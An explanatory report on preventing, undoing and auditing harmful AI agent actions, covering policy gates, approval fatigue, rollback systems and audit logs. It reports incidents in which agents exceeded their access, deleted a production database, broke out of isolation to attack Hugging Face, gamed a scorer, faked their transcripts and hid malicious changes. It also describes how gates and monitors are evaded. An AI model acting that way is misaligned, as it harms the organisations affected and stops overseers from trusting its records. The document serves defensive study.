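Policies also go out of date when the agent's work changes. For ActGov, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft rules over ten rounds, with people reviewing the results. Under the policy written for AgentDojo, the agent completed 10% of tasks on AgentDyn, compared with 60% under a policy written for AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded, but only because the agent could do so little. An operator who gives an agent a new tool can expect a milder version of the same problem until someone updates the rules.

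### Approval fatigue

Operators often have a person approve risky actions, since nobody can write a rule for everything. Kaptein and colleagues warned that overloaded reviewers may stop examining requests properly, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented.

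The 97% figure doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because careless testers got through more prompts. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that users need fewer prompts. Even so, the testers' approval was a weak check on clearly dangerous commands.

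Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off Claude Code's permission checks at some point or told it not to ask again about shell commands.

A classifier that replaces the person also makes mistakes. Sistla and colleagues tested auto mode on the same runs as Tether, and it caught 91.6% of the attacks but wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. It didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Difficult cases then go back to users, who did badly in the experiment, although they may pay more attention to a prompt they rarely see.

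Limiting how often an agent can request approval may help. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an agent under an attacker's full control, with a human reviewer but no gate. The agent always got a severe action approved eventually by asking repeatedly. When the system automatically refused every request after the first for each task, the agent succeeded in 17% of cases. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how reviewers tire, but with any fallible reviewer, repeated attempts raise the chance that one is approved. Another way to reduce requests is to ask only about irreversible actions.

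### Four ways prevention fails

A gate can enforce the wrong policy. If someone types the assistant's payment cap as $5,000 instead of $500, even a perfectly reliable gate will allow a $4,000 transfer. The rule may also be correct but badly coded. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 attacks, many of which disguised a forbidden call, for example by slipping an extra recipient into a list. A simple check of each call's details would have let 18 of the attacks through, and a more careful check would have let 6 through. Proofs like those for Tether can show that a policy meets its stated requirements, but not that those requirements are complete.

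A correct policy can still allow a harmful act. For example, the assistant might pay $400, which is within the cap, to a fraudster posing as a supplier. Aljumaily and colleagues found this kind of failure when they ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks containing instructions planted by an attacker. Their strictest gate allowed only what the user's task required. The smaller model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 64% of 156 runs, and the larger model in 84%, but the gate let through only 2 attacks with the smaller model and 12 with the larger.

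All 14 belonged to a single task, in which the agent had to report the status of a pressure reading. The planted instruction was to write a false report, and the policy allowed the agent to write the report. Each task accounted for 12 of the 156 runs, so the larger model wrote the false report every time. The gate's success on the other 12 tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the same list of permitted actions to configure the gate and to decide what counted as a violation. No rule about who may write which file would have caught the false report, because a person or model would have had to compare it with the actual readings. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22% in the other need this kind of judgement about content.

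An action may also bypass the gate. FORGE checks only the channels its operator has connected to it, so code that opens its own network connection can avoid it. On AgentDojo, 0.2% of attacks still had a real effect under FORGE's own policy, and these worked through the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check. The planted instruction that reached the notification agent also bypassed a check, because CaMeL never examined the request as untrusted data. Tether cannot track what happens inside databases and background processes, so it has a stricter policy that blocks both.

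Finally, the operator may rely on isolation that doesn't exist. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a practice machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. The models were also running without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, as is standard in such tests, so there was no second control to stop them.

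The false statement in the prompt may have made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had played down evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but another, Claude Mythos 5, carried on despite strong evidence of this. Anthropic later tested its other safeguards on the three incidents it had studied closely. The cybersecurity classifiers from a released model would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two.

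Effective isolation would not have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. That test needed limits on what the model could do online. In the four earlier cases, someone could have found the problem before the run by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

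## When can an agent's action be undone?

If a harmful action gets past every gate, the operator may still be able to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring exactly the state that existed before an action:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. Someone with the authority to write that state back can do so.
3. No outsider has seen the change, received anything because of it, or acted on it.

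Suppose the assistant overwrites a private spreadsheet. All three conditions hold if the operator's file system keeps old versions, the operator has permission to restore them, and nobody outside has opened the file. When the assistant makes the $100 transfer that breaks the payment cap, the bank has a record of both earlier balances, but the operator cannot take money out of the supplier's account, and the supplier may already have spent it. An email to an outsider fails the third condition as soon as it arrives, even if the sender's software can later delete it from the inbox.

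Waghmare and Sufi apply the second condition strictly. The agent's own side must be able to restore the earlier state without help from anyone else. Otherwise they class the action as hard to recover, because recovery depends on whether an outside party is willing and available to help.

Reversion needs all three conditions. When one is not met, compensation may still be possible. If the supplier refunds the $100, the operator gets the money back, but has been without it for a few days and may have paid a fee. Both bank statements also show two transfers where there should have been none. Whether the refund is good enough depends on what the people affected will accept.

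A more capable model cannot avoid the costs of undoing an action it has already taken. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes this argument about users who change their minds partway through a task. If the agent has already booked a room for the wrong date, even a perfect planner has to pay the cancellation fee. The paper's method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and can't be exactly undone, returns to the point just before it, and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, this produced results about as good as starting over and discarded about one-fifteenth as much completed work.

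### Sagas

Databases have long handled failures by making transactions all-or-nothing. The database locks the records involved until the transaction finishes, and restores them if it fails. This works badly for jobs that take hours or days, because other transactions that need those records have to wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, each of which takes effect immediately. The sequence is a saga if the database can guarantee that either every step finishes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that did.

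Suppose the assistant has to arrange a meeting in a hired room:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the room | Cancel the reservation |
| 2 | Pay a $300 deposit | Obtain a refund |
| 3 | Email the guests the address | None |

If the payment fails, the assistant only has to cancel the reservation. If the venue floods after the guests have received their email, the assistant has to compensate for every step, starting with the latest. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the assistant cancelled the reservation first, the venue might no longer have a booking to refund.

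The email has no compensating action, since the assistant can't take back what the guests have read. Zhai and colleagues do count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. That is reasonable if the email gave the wrong address, but a correction wouldn't help a guest whose medical records were in it. Operators can at least have the assistant send the email last, after the steps most likely to fail have succeeded.

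Sagas also give up some of the protection that locks provide, because other people can see each step's effects before the whole job is finished. While the assistant holds the room, the venue may turn away another customer, who then books elsewhere. Cancelling the reservation frees the room but doesn't bring that customer back.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to teams of AI agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train. Each booking comes with a cancellation procedure. If the fourth booking fails, the system cancels the third, second and first in that order, then replans the affected part of the trip. It also records which bookings depend on which others, so it doesn't have to cancel everything when one changes.

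SagaLLM keeps these records outside the language model. An agent can't reliably undo actions it has lost track of, and SagaLLM's tests suggest that models do lose track. One test involved getting several friends to a wedding on time after a traffic accident disrupted the plan at 1:00 pm. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had one of them leaving for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40.

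The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng worked through four planning problems and reported no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also report that GPT-o1 produced a workable schedule. The problems were planning exercises, so they did not test whether an airline or hotel would accept a cancellation.

### Undo systems with measured results

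STRATUS is a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems without human help. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed it so that a failed repair should never leave the system worse than before. A repair goes like this:

1. One agent takes exclusive control, so that no other agent can change the system at the same time.
2. It records the current state and a severity score, which combines the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
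3. It runs up to 20 commands. The software adds each change to a stack, together with the state it replaced.
4. It measures the severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent works back through the stack, reversing the latest change first.

In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty software image, which raises the severity from 15 to 30. The undo agent then brings it back to 15. If a command has no corresponding undo, STRATUS either refuses it or substitutes a command that has one. For instance, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

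Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems, and it solved 9 (69%). When they let the agent retry without first undoing its failed attempt, it solved 3, and with only one attempt it solved 2. The sample is small, but the gap is large. Without the undo step, each failed repair plausibly left more damage for the next one to deal with. With the extra attempts, STRATUS averaged about 14 minutes per problem, compared with just over a minute for the single-attempt version.

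The guarantee that things never get worse assumes that every undo works perfectly, which Chen and colleagues concede is hard to achieve in complex systems. It also compares only the states before and after a repair, so things can get worse during the repair itself. In another example, the severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. The other agents never act on the intermediate state, but a customer whose request fails during those minutes will notice it. The severity score would also not reflect a leak of confidential data that triggered no alert.

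*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar ability to agents that do long engineering tasks. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves the files in the agent's workspace and the text in the model's context. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

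With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised task success from 62.2% to 87.8% on MettleBench, a set of 82 tasks that AgentRewind's developers built from existing benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, success rose less, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The second result probably better reflects ordinary work, because many MettleBench tasks involve operations that the usual tools cannot reverse.

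Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and found that a partial undo can be worse than none. When they rewound the agent's context but not the files, the agent was working from an outdated description of the files. Success on MettleBench fell to 43.9%, well below the result without any rewinding. Without the note about the failed attempt, success was 51.2%.

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. Rewinding does not withdraw a request the agent has already sent to an outside service. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes hiding a step's effects until the system has validated them, then releasing or discarding them. Work in a private copy is easy to discard because nobody else has seen it. But the paper's definition must still allow for compensation, since some external actions take effect as soon as the agent performs them.

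### Checking for an undo before acting

STRATUS refuses to run a command that has no undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of this check to customer-service agents. Before each change, POLAR searches a hand-written list of tools and their inverses for a sequence that would reverse it. It scores each step of that sequence between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a compensating action scores less depending on what it would lose, and an irreversible action scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.8.

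Suppose cancelling a reservation scores 1 and a refund with a small fee scores 0.9. A job with just those two steps scores 0.9 and passes. Adding the email to the guests lowers the score to 0, because one irreversible step makes the whole job irreversible.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three simulated businesses, and average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. At the airline, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. In the shop, the score of one strong model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The losses probably occurred because customers often want something irreversible, which a competent agent would have done correctly without POLAR. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so the experiment can't show whether the losses would be worthwhile where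 mistakes are very harmful.

Operators who want a check of this kind need to know which tools have an undo. Waghmare and Sufi's study, published in November 2026, labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Of these, 333 only read information. The other 203 change something:

| Label | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
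| Restorable | All three conditions hold | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | 115 |

By this count, 57% of the tools that change anything are irreversible. However, the labels are drafts the researchers produced with AI assistance. One of the researchers, Sufi, reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 tools Sufi rated, only 75 (51%) kept their label, while 67 moved to a more severe one and 6 to a milder one. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable, yet Sufi put only 2 tools in that class. Many disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change or who could reverse it. The figure of 115 is therefore a rough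 estimate, and the review gives more reason to think it too low than too high.

The researchers then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find out when a gate based on these labels would have paused for a person's approval. The gate let read-only and restorable actions proceed and required approval for the rest. Once an agent had read any data, the gate also treated every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list. The researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the gate would have paused all 29. A simpler gate that required approval for every change would have paused 18.

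All 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, since an agent can put stolen data into the address it requests. When the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18, so the five-level labels contributed little to the improvement.

The labels didn't reduce the number of interruptions either. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler gate. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request. So many requests are a concern because people often approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers found. A replay can't show how a person would have answered or what the agent would have tried next.

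### Restoring over other people's work

The same study tested whether undoing an agent's action could itself cause harm. In one test, an agent edited a text file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change and also erased the colleague's. The undo still counted as a complete success under the definition of exact restoration, because the file looked exactly as it had before the agent edited it.

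Databases and version control had the same problem. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also deleted the row. In Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, a colleague made a commit (a saved set of changes) after the agent made one. The standard command for undoing the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

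Two safeguards worked in these tests. The cautious one checks whether anything has changed since the agent acted and, if so, leaves the decision to a person. The other compares three versions of the file (before the agent's edit, after it, and now) and removes only the agent's part. This second safeguard preserved the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged.

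Work done after a mistake makes it important to undo the mistake quickly. A snapshot is probably still safe to restore after a minute, but restoring it a week later on a busy shared system could do more damage than the agent did. The tests did not cover undoing an action while people are making changes, which would be harder still.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, removed both the database and the backups stored with it. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane said the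 deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had been doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details failed, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. According to Railway's own write-up (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent found an access token on the user's computer that happened to cover everything in the account, and used it to send the deletion request directly to Railway's programming interface. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface deleted volumes immediately.

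Railway restored the data within days, though its early messages had suggested that it could not recover the database or any backups. Crane had said that three months of reservations were gone, according to the television station 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all of its data back, and Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete.

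Abdelwahab doesn't state which copy Railway used. The most likely source is the "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site for every customer, in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" on the website, so they may still have existed. Either way, a copy of the earlier state survived the agent's request, but PocketOS couldn't reach it and depended on Railway to restore it. By Waghmare and Sufi's strict test, the deletion was hard to recover from, even though PocketOS eventually lost nothing.

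Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and now delays the deletion of backups too. That would have let PocketOS cancel the deletion itself, but it doesn't help when an agent overwrites data through ordinary writes instead of deleting it. A customer posting as denseflux described such a case in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*. The customer had asked an agent to set up a new program, and the agent connected the program to the existing database and then overwrote the database. The customer's plan did not include backups, and Railway's support bot replied that the company doesn't restore data after actions of this kind.

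Backups also have to go back far enough. According to Railway's *Backups* page, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent corrupts records and nobody notices for a week, every remaining daily backup contains the corrupted version. The customer then needs a weekly or monthly copy, and restoring it would erase everything entered since that copy was made.

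### Reversal on blockchains

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Programs have moved money on blockchains for years with no bank or administrator to reverse a mistaken payment, so designers have had to find other ways to undo such payments.

The first is to make a group of actions succeed or fail together. On Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments, one transaction can carry out several steps. If a required condition fails, the whole transaction reverts and every balance returns to what it was, apart from a fee for the computing. Suppose the assistant holds ether, Ethereum's currency, and needs to pay a supplier $98 in digital dollars. It can put the exchange, a check that it received at least $98, and the payment into one transaction. If the price moves and the exchange yields only $95, the assistant keeps its ether,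 minus the fee, and the supplier receives nothing.

This is better than a saga because nobody can act on a half-finished job, so there is nothing to compensate for. But it covers only what happens on the ledger. If the assistant emails the supplier before the transaction reverts, the email remains sent. A payment to a fraudster can also satisfy every written condition, just as it can satisfy a gate's policy, and the payment is then final.

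The DAO theft showed how hard it is to reverse a final transaction. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum and raised ether worth about $150 million in 2016. That June, an attacker found that the program paid out withdrawals before updating the account's balance. By repeatedly requesting another withdrawal before the update, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Ethereum did not revert the transactions because they followed the program's code.

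The fund's rules happened to hold the withdrawn ether in a separate account for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to look for a remedy. They first planned to freeze the money, but dropped the idea when researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. They then proposed changing the ledger to move the ether to a new program from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July 2016. The change left everyone else's transactions in place, so it didn't erase later work.

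Opponents argued that a ledger was worth having only if nobody could alter its past entries. They continued to run the original version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the theft was never reversed. In terms of the three conditions, the ledger held a perfect record of the earlier balances, but nobody had the authority to restore them. The community had to create that authority, and it split in the process. An operator whose assistant sends $100 to the wrong address can't expect a community to change its ledger to return the money.

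Newer systems deliberately build in the waiting time. An optimistic rollup saves money by processing transactions outside Ethereum and then posting the results to it. Ethereum accepts each result provisionally and allows a challenge period, typically about a week, during which a challenger can prove it wrong. A successful challenge cancels the result, and whoever posted it can lose a deposit. The result becomes final only after the challenge period, meaning that nobody can reverse it under the system's rules. Users have to wait until then to withdraw money from the rollup to Ethereum.

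A challenge period therefore keeps an action reversible by delaying the point at which it becomes final. Railway's 48-hour delay works the same way, and so would a rule that holds the assistant's larger transfers until the next day. The method works only if somebody checks during the waiting period and the recipient can wait. A deletion on Friday evening becomes final on Sunday evening if nobody looks until Monday, and a plumber dealing with a burst boiler may not start work until the money arrives. Some firms advance money to rollup users immediately for a fee, but the firm then carries the risk that the withdrawal fails.

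### Does easy undo invite carelessness?

Making mistakes cheap to reverse might lead agents to make more of them and operators to supervise less closely, but undo could still be worthwhile. Suppose an assistant spoils 2 of every 100 files it edits, and each costs $50 to recreate, for a total of $100. If an undo reduces the cost to $5 per file, the assistant would have to spoil more than 20 files in 100 before the operator was worse off. If the undo fails one time in ten, the average cost rises to $9.50, and the assistant would still have to spoil 11 files in 100.

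The objection is stronger for actions that the undo doesn't cover. An agent used to trying things and reversing them might treat an email or a payment the same way. An operator who knows that backups exist might also give the agent more access than it needs, then discover, as PocketOS did, that a single request can reach the backups too.

The experiments on undo systems provide little direct evidence on whether the ability to undo actions makes agents careless. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of its problems, and five or more times in over 30%. These retries may reflect hard problems rather than carelessness, since the version with only one attempt usually failed too. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' case studies, an agent that could rewind and one that couldn't both ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote files they had been told to preserve. Only the agent that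 could rewind recovered the original files and finished the task.

A second set of STRATUS results gives the objection more support. On the ITBench benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In 8 problems, it restarted the affected components one after another, taking advantage of the fact that a restart cleared the simulated faults. Chen and colleagues note that this might not work on real faults, which often persist after a restart. Easy retries encourage this kind of trial and error, although an agent without an undo could have found the same trick.

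One precaution is to let the agent request an undo but not decide whether it happens. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a request to go back triggers a review by a second model, which can tell the agent to carry on. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress at intervals, more often when the work seems to be going badly, and the system limits the total number of rollbacks. The system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods it was compared with. This shows that undo can be restricted without reducing performance, but not that unrestricted undo makes agents careless.

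None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give the same agent the same tasks, tell it in half of the runs that it can reverse every change, and count the mistakes in its first attempts. The test should also include a few actions that can't be reversed, to find out whether any carelessness extends to them.

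## What can an audit establish after the fact?

Often nobody is watching when an agent acts, and an operator can't undo a harmful action until somebody notices it. An audit can uncover the action later, but only if the records are good enough. Suppose a bank statement shows $550 in payments to one supplier in a day, $50 over the assistant's cap. The gate may have failed, someone may have raised the cap that morning, or another program may have used the assistant's payment key. The auditor can't tell which happened from the statement alone and needs a better record.

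### What to record

A useful log entry has five parts:

| Part | Entry for the last $100 | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | $100 to the supplier at 14:32, with the bank's reference | What happened |
| Inputs | The user's request and the invoice the assistant had read | Whether a planted instruction caused the payment |
| Identity | The run, the account and the model version | Whether a different program made it |
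| Authority | The user who asked, and the permission they had given | Whether anyone approved it |
| Policy in force | A $500 cap, with $450 already spent | Whether the payment broke a rule at the time |

The gate or the payment tool should write the log entry, because an agent that keeps its own record can leave things out. If the log includes everything the assistant reads, it will contain the personal data that the assistant's email rule protects, so the operator has to guard the log as carefully as the data.

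### Making alterations visible

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. In a chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

Suppose entry 40 records the $100 transfer, and someone later changes it to $10. The entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. The culprit can update that copy, but this changes entry 41, so entry 42 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash in moments. The operator therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to a place the culprit can't reach, such as a customer's computer or a public blockchain. Any change to the entries before that hash will conflict with the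 outside copy.

The chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since that hash was sent out. If the assistant makes a transfer that nobody logs, the chain has no gap, because the next entry links to the last one logged. An entry that was false from the start will also pass every check of the chain. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record kept by somebody else. If the bank lists 31 transfers and the log lists 30, one is missing from the log.

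### How much to check

Few operators have enough staff to review everything an agent does, so auditors take samples. If an auditor checks a random share q of actions, they miss a single violation with probability 1 − q and all of k violations with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Share checked | 1 violation | 20 violations | 100 violations |
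|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get past a fallible gate, but repeated violations also make a sampling audit more likely to catch at least one. Sampling works badly against a single large violation. If an assistant sends $50,000 to a fraudster once, an audit that checks 5% of payments has a 95% chance of missing it, so it makes sense to check every large payment and sample the small ones.

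The formula is correct only if the auditor recognises every violation in the sample and picks each action separately. If the auditor recognises only 80% of violations, a 5% check works like a 4% check, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 violations falls from 64% to 56%. If the auditor instead picks 5% of an agent's runs and reads each one in full, the chance of catching any of 20 violations that all happened in one run is only 5%. However, reading whole runs is the only way to find violations made up of several permitted steps.

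### The inspection game

The number of violations may depend on how often the auditor checks. Game theorists study this as the inspection game, in which the auditor and the audited party each respond to what they expect the other to do.

Suppose an operator gains $100 by letting its assistant break a rule, but loses $400 overall if the auditor catches it. A check costs the auditor $10, and catching a violation is worth $200 to the auditor. If the auditor always checks, the operator obeys and the checks are a waste of money. If the auditor then stops checking, the operator goes back to breaking the rule. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random:

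- The operator is indifferent when the chance of a check, p, satisfies 100(1 − p) = 400p, which gives p = 20%.
- The auditor is indifferent when the chance of a violation, v, satisfies 200v = 10, which gives v = 5%.

A harsher penalty doesn't reduce violations in this game. If the operator's loss rises to $900, the auditor checks only 10% of the time, and the violation rate stays at 5% because it depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits. Cutting the cost of a check to $2 lowers the violation rate to 1%, which is a good argument for having software read the logs if the software is reliable.

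The auditor can do better by committing to a rate in advance. If the operator knows that the auditor will check 21% of the time whatever happens, breaking the rule loses money on average, so the operator obeys. A program that picks actions to check at random can keep this commitment more easily than an inspector with a budget to protect. This reasoning applies to an operator who cares about money. Whether the probability of detection changes an AI agent's own behavior is a separate question.

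### Permitting first and checking later

Most access control systems refuse any action that nobody has authorised. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued that refusing can also cause harm. In Povey's example, a user with an urgent deadline comes in early and finds that someone has changed the printer settings. The user isn't normally allowed to edit them, and the administrator isn't there.

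Povey sorts actions into legitimate, dangerous and questionable ones. The rules allow legitimate actions and forbid dangerous ones. Questionable actions need privileges the user normally lacks, but may be justified. An optimistic system allows them and lets an administrator review them later. To keep this safe, Povey requires that every questionable action have a compensating action and that the system confirm who the user is. The system must also keep a log that nobody can edit, containing everything needed to reconstruct the action and the step that would reverse it.

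The approach assumes that people are mostly trustworthy, that they rarely need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair the damage. Povey thought it suited health care better than accounting, where the risk of fraud is too high. By the same reasoning, an operator might let the assistant reorganise shared files and review the changes later, but shouldn't let it exceed its payment cap. The first two assumptions are also less safe for AI agents. A planted instruction can make a well-behaved agent act against its user, and a busy agent can take questionable actions far more often than a clerk does.

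Hospitals use a similar method, known as "breaking the glass". A doctor who has no routine access to a patient's record can open it in an emergency, usually by giving a reason, and the system logs the access for review. This is riskier than Povey's scheme because the disclosure can't be undone.

The review can also fail in practice. In 2006 Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides. They found that staff used overrides too often to count as exceptions, and that the log was too large and the recorded reasons too uninformative to make auditing for misuse feasible. Peisert and Bishop likewise concluded in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (2010) that break-the-glass methods still had gaps. An operator who lets agents override a gate should therefore cap overrides at a number that somebody can review.

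### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 went on to help break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

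The auditors compared a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, with transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. To test whether this set was complete, they took a random sample of messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

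OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. A new sample of 100 messages indicated that the agents in this set had written well over 95% of the messages on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. A hash chain can't replace this comparison between two records. The comparison changed the findings, because the investigators learned only with the larger set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

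The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on numbers. Between 30% and 40% of ExploitGym's exercises are impossible to solve in the required way, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in how the scorer worked, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. However, an AI system classified the agents, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work carefully. They also found the two motives hard to separate.

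The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. It didn't, so agents that had worked out the correct answers by forbidden means could simply have submitted those answers. Instead, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The prospect of an audit led agents to target the records rather than follow the rules, a possibility that the inspection game leaves out.

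At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or outputs that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. Agents could also have altered the message board. They had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI made its copy on 20 July. The investigators saw no successful deletions or edits, but couldn't rule them out. An earlier copy, stored out of the agents' reach, would have removed most of this doubt.

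The transcripts also didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it, and they tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody on the team knew why.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The model once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Software can make frequent checks affordable, but someone still has to verify its work.

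### What an agent's reasoning can prove

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which can show what an agent took into account. One agent in the attack wrote that the break-in was "outside intended scope" but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This is strong evidence that the agent recognised the limit rather than misunderstanding its instructions. The agents that wanted to falsify their transcripts didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, possibly because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. If later models learn that auditors read their reasoning, they may write it less candidly.

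It is much harder to draw conclusions from what an agent didn't write. The reasoning a model writes before acting isn't guaranteed to mention everything that influenced the action. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Yet some agents submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions, which looks like concealment regardless of what their reasoning said. In one such case, the AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

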